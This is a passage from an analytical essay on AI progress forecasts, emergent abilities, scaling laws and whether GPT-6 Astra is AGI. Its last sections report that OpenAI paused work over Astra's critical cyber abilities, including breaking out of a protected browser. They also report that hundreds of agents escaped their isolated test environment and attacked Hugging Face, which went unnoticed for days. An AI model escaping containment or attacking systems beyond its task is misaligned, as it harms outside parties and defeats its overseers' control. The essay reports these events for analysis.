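because both of them had expected that. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so it would also be reasonable to change one's mind less. He had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. In 2025 that was the sixth, and neither system solved it.

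The medal supports the view that forecasts come too late, but Yudkowsky had considered it unlikely too, while other people had not. A play-money betting market that one reader opened on the question stood at 58% at one point, which another reader thought was too high, so he bet it down to 40%. A different reader guessed that most people who worked in deep learning would give a higher probability than Yudkowsky. Christiano answered that most academics in AI would probably side with him, but admitted that the possibility of the reader being right made him uneasy about the bet. Anyone who says the medal surprised "the experts" therefore has to say which experts.

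### Why milestones that have arrived look early

People often argue that forecasts are too late by listing things AI has already done and the later dates that experts had given for them. Such a list would make forecasts look too late even if the experts had no bias, because it leaves out the forecasts that were too early.

Suppose forecasters expect ten milestones in year 10, and the milestones actually arrive in years

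5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15

The errors are symmetric and the average arrival is year 10, so these forecasters have no bias at all. Now suppose somebody checks their record in year 8. Four milestones have arrived, and on average they were early by

(5 + 4 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 3.5 years

None has arrived late, because in year 8 nothing forecast for year 10 can be late yet. A critic could truthfully say that every milestone reached so far came sooner than the experts had predicted. By year 12 seven have arrived, and they look early by

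(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 − 1 − 2) / 7 ≈ 1.7 years

The apparent bias disappears completely only in year 15, when the last one arrives.

The remedy is to choose the date first and then count everything that was due by then. By year 10, five of the ten have arrived, as unbiased forecasters would expect.

Questions with a fixed date avoid this selection effect because they get an answer whatever happens in AI. Steinhardt's four questions were all due to be answered on 30 June 2022, and AI Digest's questions about the end of 2025 and the bet on the Olympiad also had fixed dates. Retelling only the surprising answers could still bring the selection effect back, so it is important that Steinhardt and Epoch AI reported the others as well.

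The 2022 tournament is a mixed case. Its questions about test scores had a fixed date, but participants also had to predict the year of the first Olympiad gold. That question is among the 38 only because the event has already happened, and it wouldn't be there if the first gold were coming in 2045. Leaving it out makes the experts look better. If the three remaining outcomes were as strongly correlated as possible, the experts' forecasts would imply a 21.4% chance of all three, which is unremarkable. The superforecasters' forecasts would still imply only 7.2%.

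### Milestones forecast in 2016

A 2016 survey allows a fairer test. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, with each milestone going to a random group of at least 24 researchers. They gave 20 of the milestones at least an even chance of happening within ten years. That period ended in the summer of 2026, so we can now count how many of the 20 have happened and how many are overdue.

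Unbiased forecasters would expect somewhat more than ten. Thirteen of the 20 are about language, speech, pictures or code, and current systems can do most of these. For example, the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in early 2026, and GPT-4 could do so in 2023. Five are about games. In 2020 a DeepMind program beat the standard human score on all 57 of the usual Atari games, five years ahead of the forecast. But people were still winning at Angry Birds in 2019, when the researchers expected a program to beat the best players.

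The last two of the 20 tasks need a robot, and both forecasts were too early. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by early 2022, and one to assemble any LEGO set from the instructions by late 2024.

On a cautious count, at least a dozen of the 20 have happened, and several of the others are arguable. One arguable case is StarCraft II, a war game, where the target was a program that could beat the best human players at least half the time. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in 2019 and later ranked above 99.8% of players, but it never clearly beat the best. Depending on how one counts such cases, the researchers' forecasts were either about right or moderately too late.

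They made some much larger errors about the 12 milestones they expected after 2026. They thought AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in about 2050. In November 2025, more than 24 years earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student had scored 90. But the selection effect applies fully to this error, because nobody can yet know how accurate the other late forecasts are, such as whether AI will write a best-selling novel before or after 2049.

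The same thing could soon happen with a newer forecast. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. That 60% covered all the years up to 2040, including 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. If mathematicians accept it as a solution, many people will nonetheless say that it came 14 years early.

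Whether forecasts of specific milestones were too early or too late has depended mostly on the kind of task. Researchers tended to expect success in language and mathematics later than it came, and success with robots and cars too early. Averaging these errors into a single bias hides the more useful pattern that researchers misjudged which tasks would be hard.

### Dates for general intelligence

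The same survey's combined forecast for machines that outdo people at every task was around 2060. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected them in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected them in 74. Forecasts differed little by seniority or citation count.

This date hardly moved for several years. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed 296 researchers in late 2019 and got 2060 for a slightly weaker definition. AI Impacts still got about 2060 in 2022. After ChatGPT came out, the group's next survey, in autumn 2023, gave 2047, which was 13 years earlier than its estimate from little more than a year before.

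Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. The 49 whose answers they could match had moved their forecast for general intelligence from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people this could easily be chance. But researchers as a whole had brought forward several of the nearer milestones, and the best-selling novel by 25 years. So they could see AI improving faster than they had expected at particular tasks without concluding that strong AI was any closer. This could be consistent if they thought those tasks required less general intelligence than people had assumed.

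The gap between experts and enthusiasts is still wide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The Institute counts a machine as AGI only if it outdoes nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. On Metaculus in July 2026, the forecast for a "weakly general" AI, which only has to pass a short list of tests, was August 2028.

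The Metaculus date had moved later since August 2025, which looks like evidence that forecasters had been too optimistic. But the date of something that hasn't happened tends to move later by itself. Suppose that a forecaster thinks an event equally likely at any time in the next ten years. The median date is then five years away. If a year passes and nothing happens, nine years are left, and the median is now

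1 + 9/2 = 5.5 years

after the original forecast. It has moved half a year later even though the forecaster has learnt nothing except that the event didn't happen in the first year. A small delay over eleven months is therefore no sign of a mistake. By the same reasoning, when the date moves closer, as it did in the surveys between 2022 and 2023, forecasters must have seen something that changed their minds.

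AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, provides better evidence of excessive optimism. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025 and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A reader who commented on this comparison thought that even the test scores overstated progress. He cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that maintainers would reject about half of the software fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

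But the forecasters then moved their dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that by August the group's dates were slightly earlier again. Other forecasters had gone the opposite way in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Even people who follow AI for a living have changed their dates by a year or more within months.

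These revisions don't show whether forecasts of strong AI are too early or too late, because they only record changes of opinion, and strong AI hasn't arrived to settle which opinion was right. Failed forecasts can't settle it either, because the selection effect now works in reverse. Until strong AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and no forecast can be shown to be too late. Simon's prediction for 1985 is already known to be wrong, but if somebody in 1965 predicted strong AI for 2100 and it arrives in 2035, nobody can identify that error until 2035.

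A question with a fixed date would avoid this problem. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the experts at 9%.

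## Whether trained systems gain abilities nobody aimed at

Forecasters have often misjudged how well AI would do on particular tests, but developers can predict a language model's loss, its error in guessing the next token (a word or part of a word), very accurately. As well as the law for compute given earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found one for model size. For a model with N parameters and plenty of training data, the loss was about

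L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant, roughly 8.8 × 10¹³ for the text they used. The loss followed a curve of the same kind, called a power law, when they increased the data, and some of their curves held over a ten-million-fold range. The network's proportions, such as its number of layers, made hardly any difference as long as the number of parameters stayed the same.

By this formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, has a loss of about 2.3, the same as if it gave every correct token a probability of 10%. Extending the curve to 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, gives a loss of about 1.6, or a probability of 20%. These figures would help someone decide whether to pay for the larger model, but they don't indicate that it would be able to add three-digit numbers, which much smaller models almost never did correctly.

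The loss can't fall all the way to zero, because nobody can predict every word of a new text. Many scaling laws therefore include a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the form

L(C) = L_∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is the compute, L_∞ is the floor, and A and α are positive numbers that developers find by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. The slope can differ from one range or training method to another, so extending the curve is always something of a gamble.

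OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting such a curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI used it to predict GPT-4's final loss very accurately, shortly after the training run began and without any results from the run.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write correct short programs on a test called HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. So developers can sometimes predict a useful ability as well as the loss. But OpenAI's method only works on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally. It can't predict skills that the small models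 show no sign of, which are the ones most likely to surprise people.

### Skills that appear suddenly

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, collected several such cases. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the full model 80%. DeepMind's Gopher improved abruptly on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing would score 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, but the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

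Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's individual abilities to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting it for a whole season. For example, arithmetic makes up a tiny part of the training text, so a model can get much better at it while its average loss hardly changes.

A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of examples. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The most instructive example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training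 a model of similar size that read text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which used about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without any such change. Even GPT-3's own developers had underestimated what more scaling could do.

Some methods of using a model also help only above a certain size. Prompting models to work step by step improved their answers to mathematical word problems only when the models had at least about 100 billion parameters. Anyone who had tried it only on small models would have concluded that it didn't work.

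These thresholds can change, however. Wei and colleagues report that training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same ability from smaller models with a different architecture. On MMLU, DeepMind's Chinchilla did well with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and a similar amount of compute. The size at which a skill appears therefore depends partly on how well people trained the model, which makes skills harder to predict from size alone.

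### How much depends on the scoring

Some of the jumps may come from the way researchers scored the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, three computer scientists at Stanford, argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). (Rylan Schaeffer, the lead author, isn't the Schaeffer who wrote about Go programs.)

Suppose that an answer counts as right only if all of its L tokens are right, and that the model has the same independent chance p of getting each one right. The share of right answers is then

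p^L

LeCun used the same calculation to argue that long answers go off course. The table shows what happens as p rises.

| Accuracy per token | Right answers, 10 tokens | Right answers, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | Almost none |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

If a model family's per-token accuracy improved steadily from 0.80 to 0.95, its accuracy on ten-token answers would rise from 11% to 60%. On hundred-token answers, it would still score under 1% at 0.95, then become very good over the last few percentage points of per-token accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't fully independent, but the curves they calculated this way look much like the published ones.

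GPT-3's improvement at addition also looks less abrupt after this conversion, though it is still large. For three-digit answers, getting 1% right takes an accuracy of about 22% per digit, getting 8% right takes about 43%, and getting 80% right takes about 93%.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 90% of the time, since

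0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

and researchers may then conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires the whole answer to match, and the other gives credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the right option highest.

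The multiple-choice rule can create a jump even though each answer is a single choice. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.35 while its probability for the most likely wrong option falls from 0.36 to 0.34, its score on that question goes from zero to full marks. The researchers rescored a Google model family, LaMDA, with a measure based on the probabilities, and its jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps where nobody had reported any, by taking image networks whose errors shrank smoothly with size and counting an image as a success only if the error was below a cutoff.

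Rylan Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", the paper he co-wrote, is more cautious and says that language models may still have emergent abilities.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports several replies to the Stanford paper. Jason Wei has argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. He is right about what makes a model useful, since people need the whole answer to be correct, but people who gave partial credit might still have seen the improvement coming. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected, more damagingly, that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when. Alex Tamkin of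 Anthropic added that some jumps remain even when the task takes one step or the score is continuous.

Scoring also doesn't easily explain a trend that changes direction. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was a good one regardless of how it turned out, OpenAI's models got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Strict scoring would have hidden a steady rise in accuracy per token, but it wouldn't have made the larger models look worse than the smaller ones. Anyone who extrapolated from the earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do badly.

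*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a mathematical counterexample. It describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Scoring the model more leniently wouldn't remove this limit. Unlike the other limits, this one can be worked out before training, so an ability can appear suddenly and still be foreseen. Fermi's team similarly knew in advance which layer of their reactor would start the chain reaction.

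The scoring argument probably explains most of the jumps on BIG-Bench, and it gives developers a practical way to get more warning. But it works only for tasks somebody has thought to test. Researchers can plot a model's progress at addition because they know to test it. Wei and colleagues think people probably don't know all the tasks that language models can already do from a prompt.

### Attempts to predict abilities since 2025

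Researchers can still predict a model's loss much better than its specific abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes how accuracy on a task often follows a simple power law when the training method stays fixed. These trends frequently break across models that different developers trained in different ways. Two models that used about the same compute can differ a great deal, because training after pre-training often brings out abilities that had stayed hidden.

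Some researchers therefore predict in two steps, first loss from compute and then the score on a task from loss. The second step is harder. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to avoid a fixed formula because performance changes with scale in different ways on different tasks, but it still describes reliable prediction as a challenge.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee that every ability will improve, either. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) found that performance on tasks that depend on factual knowledge did not improve with scale the way procedural skills did. The paper suggests that some abilities may never emerge in a given architecture, however large the model. Results from the models and tasks it covers can't establish such a general claim, but they are a reason not to assume that scale will eventually produce every ability.

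Another dispute is mostly about definitions, so better forecasts would not settle it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on one score but gradual on a finer one. For someone worried about accidents, it matters more whether anyone was tracking the finer score at the time.

### Findings that nobody was looking for

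The examples so far were skills that researchers were already testing. In a few other cases, researchers found something in a trained network that they weren't looking for, or found something in a way they hadn't planned.

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) is the best-known example. The researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character. They then used its 4,096 internal units to judge whether reviews were favourable, and noticed that the method relied on surprisingly few of them. The value of one unit rose when the text was positive and fell when it was negative. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096. By fixing its value, the researchers could also make the network write mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable reviews.

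Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) explain in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that they were trying to get a network to represent sentiment and chose Amazon reviews for that purpose. People still often cite the result as an ability that nobody aimed at. OpenAI did say it was very surprised, but the surprise was at how well the method worked and at finding nearly all of the sentiment information in a single unit. The network's skill also stayed close to its training text. It did poorly when asked how similar in meaning two descriptions of pictures were, since such descriptions have little in common with product reviews.

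GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt is a better example. If a user types three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, the model will usually translate it. Its weights don't change while it does this, and its developers didn't give it that exercise in training. A plausible explanation is that ordinary text is full of lists, tables and repeated patterns, so a model that uses the earlier examples in a document can predict the later ones better. Even this ability wasn't wholly unexpected in 2020. OpenAI had already seen GPT-2 attempt tasks it hadn't been trained for, and built GPT-3 partly to find out whether a larger model would learn better from examples.

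The discovery of grokking involved the most luck. In grokking, a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples starts to answer new ones correctly after much more training. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in January 2022, and Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) recounts how they noticed it.

A team of researchers was teaching a small network to add numbers modulo 97, which means starting again from zero after 96, as a clock starts again after 12. In this arithmetic, 60 + 50 is 13. The network soon got its training examples right but did badly on new sums, and researchers normally stop training at that point. Then the team member running the experiment went on holiday and forgot to turn it off. Automatic tests later showed that the network had suddenly become accurate on sums it had never seen. Power, one of the researchers, said in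 a talk that the team was lucky to have forgotten the experiment.

The network had arranged the numbers in a circle. Neel Nanda, who later joined Google DeepMind, took a simpler version apart and worked out how it used them. Each number corresponds to an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles, which the network did with the help of identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

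A sum that passes 97 continues around the circle, so the network needs no separate rule for starting again. Other researchers found that networks sometimes learn a different method. About 40% of the methods the networks learned were varieties of these two, and nobody has deciphered the rest.

Nanda also found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network was already building the general method while it still relied on memorised answers. Training included a penalty on complexity, which gradually favoured the general method because it was simpler than storing every answer. Accuracy on new sums jumped only once the network had got rid of the memorised answers. A researcher who knew what to measure inside the network could have predicted the jump, but Nanda worked out what to measure only after the original team had found the effect. The networks were tiny, so whether these findings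 apply to large models is unclear.

Grokking is much like Goodyear's discovery that heat could stabilise rubber, because in both cases an accident produced a result people were already seeking. Power's team wanted a network that could do this arithmetic, and got one after an oversight let training run longer than planned. The network learned exactly the skill its examples were meant to teach.

A more recent case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's skill at computer security came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, not from training on security tasks. Such skills can be unintended and still unsurprising, since learning to find and repair faults in programs teaches much of what an attacker needs to know.

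### From an unexpected skill to general intelligence

Even if training can produce one skill nobody aimed at, concluding that it could produce general intelligence in the same way requires two further assumptions. The first is that training rewards every ability that makes up general intelligence, because the ability lowers the loss or earns points in a later stage. The second is that the network can learn each of these abilities from the available data. If both were true, developers who kept training larger models could eventually get them all without ever having listed them.

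Both assumptions hold for a growing number of abilities. The strongest evidence is learning from examples in the prompt, because it lets a model pick up many different tasks. In 2018 a network, unlike a person, had to be retrained for each new job. Larger models reduced that difference considerably, although their basic training objective was still to predict the next token.

But training may not produce some abilities, such as long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. If a model's weights stay fixed after training, it can't use them to store what it learns later, however large it is. Somebody would have to deliberately add a memory or find a way for the weights to keep changing, which makes at least this part of general intelligence less likely to arise by accident. The Word in Context test is a reason not to be too confident about this, since GPT-3's developers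 also suspected that their model needed a different design to do well on it.

The scoring dispute also matters for strong AI, because a definition that requires full marks on ten abilities is an all-or-nothing score, like the one that made addition seem to appear suddenly. A machine could improve gradually at all ten for years, then become a strong AI with one new release when it mastered the last of them. People who followed all ten scores would have plenty of warning, unlike those who checked only whether the machine qualified.

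The cases give much more support to the idea that developers could reach strong AI without predicting when or how than to the idea that they could create it while trying to make something else. Developers who train a model on almost everything people have written, hoping that it will become generally capable, could well get some of the necessary abilities without knowing which training run would produce them, or why. But these models have broad skills largely because developers deliberately gave them broad data. The network trained on reviews learned about reviews, and Power's network learned the arithmetic in its examples. A model trained only to plan delivery routes that turned out to be good at law would support the idea that a company could create strong AI unintentionally, but none of these networks did anything like that.

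## Whether a laboratory could reach strong AI without planning or noticing it

OpenAI has long said that it is trying to build AGI, which its 2018 charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On 3 September 2026 it released the model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that the company had reached AGI. If he is right, OpenAI built AGI intentionally, but the result could still have been unplanned if nobody there knew beforehand which change would produce it. Many informed people deny that Astra is AGI, so whether a laboratory would recognise strong AI is already a practical question.

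### Whether Astra is strong AI

Brockman claimed less than many headlines suggested. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim either, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

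He had expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thinks it came gradually, according to Fortune (2026). Earlier in the year, he had put himself "70 to 80% there" (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). If general ability does come gradually, a laboratory could not notice its arrival on any particular day, and people will have to choose a date afterward.

Until April 2026 OpenAI had a financial reason to determine whether it had reached AGI, because reaching it would have ended its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. The two companies then agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technological progress, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI had not published Astra's score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Astra scored 59.3% on a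 different test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of automating multi-step workflows. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures can't show whether Astra outperforms people, but they give little reason to think it does.

Astra's most widely cited result came from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. Players get no instructions, so they must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The best AI model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

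The set-ups differ in the harness, the software that shows the model each new position and carries out its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. The table gives Astra's scores at three levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much the model calculates before it answers.

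| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more than it did with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out. It also notes that much of the coverage, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% with the same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

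The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. The adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do, since customers have no reason to take away its memory between moves. A person who forgot everything except a few written notes after each move would probably play worse too. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

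OpenAI had already seen in July how much a harness could hide a model's abilities. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company, puzzled by Sol's low scores, changed two settings so that the model retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. The scores tripled. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol now completed all six. OpenAI investigated because it already believed Sol was better than its scores suggested, and a laboratory that found the low scores believable would have had much less reason to do so.

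ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. To set a human standard, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels. The standard is demanding because it leaves out people who never finished.

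Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The foundation had also said when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which makes it hard to accuse ARC Prize of changing its standard after the fact.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, also thought Astra seemed a genuine advance. But on launch day he argued in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody yet knew how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. He suggested trying it on ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. These tasks are a good test of his view because he can't make them harder now.

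In an earlier essay, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complained that people had redefined AGI as success on tests, when it originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 addresses part of this complaint, since its games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, but it doesn't address their concern about reliability in ordinary life.

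Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, declared a few days after the launch that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition. Earlier in the year, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI existed. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that could make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. A machine could meet that definition of AGI and still be far from strong AI.

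The published results show that Astra learns unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, but not that it matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Even OpenAI's leaders talk about the question differently. Days before Brockman's announcement, chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that people would be able to dispute any sign of AGI.

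### A measure that ran out of long tasks

Researchers could partly avoid the argument over definitions if they had a measure whose scores kept rising as machines became more capable. The best-known attempt is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model try them. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t is

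P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon isn't the time the model itself takes, which is often much shorter. It also doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave the model alone for that long, since it fails at half of such tasks.

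GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, a month later, METR reported only a minimum of 16 hours. METR explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long.

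A simple calculation shows how little five tasks can reveal. Treat them as independent and equally hard. A model that really succeeds half the time would complete at least four of the five with probability

(5 + 1) / 2⁵ ≈ 19%

while a model that really succeeds 80% of the time would complete three or fewer with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 26%

If a model completes nearly every task, the data don't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half, and the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR could therefore easily rank a weaker model above a stronger one.

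Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to write them and then pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each. Meanwhile the models keep improving. Recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours, which is seven doublings. If the trend continued, a model could therefore go from a horizon of two working days to one of a working year in

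7 × 4 = 28 months

That may not happen, but METR couldn't tell from its current tasks whether it had. Even a reliable time horizon of a year would apply only to the kinds of work METR tests, so it wouldn't establish general ability.

### A dangerous ability found late

OpenAI defines some dangerous abilities more precisely than it defines AGI. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets thresholds in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the top cybersecurity level, Critical, if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

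On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days and the judgement of experts. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and extended automatic monitoring for risky actions to the model's training and evaluation. Some earlier work on Astra had presumably run under controls that OpenAI now considered too weak.

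Confirming the result took another 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws, but a perfect score can't show how much more a model could do. The flaws were also public, so Astra might have learned about them in training. OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, all in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's browser. Astra scored 39%, compared with 5.5% for Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, though the test was meant to measure attacks on known ones. In separate trials, experts got it to break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer.

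Around the end of 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, the level below Critical. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. So OpenAI had foreseen the direction of progress, but it had to test Astra after training to discover that the model might have reached Critical. It could not have used a scaling law to predict whether Astra would be able to attack a particular browser.

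This was still a success in some respects, because OpenAI knew what it was looking for, found it before release and slowed down. OpenAI should similarly notice a model that can do AI research on its own, because the framework has a threshold for self-improvement. But the framework has no threshold for general intelligence, so OpenAI could build a strong AI without having any single test meant to detect it.

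The company took much longer to notice what some of its other models were doing in July. During a cybersecurity test, hundreds of agents escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The attack left traces on another company's computers, but an improvement in reasoning might leave none, so a laboratory could miss it for longer.

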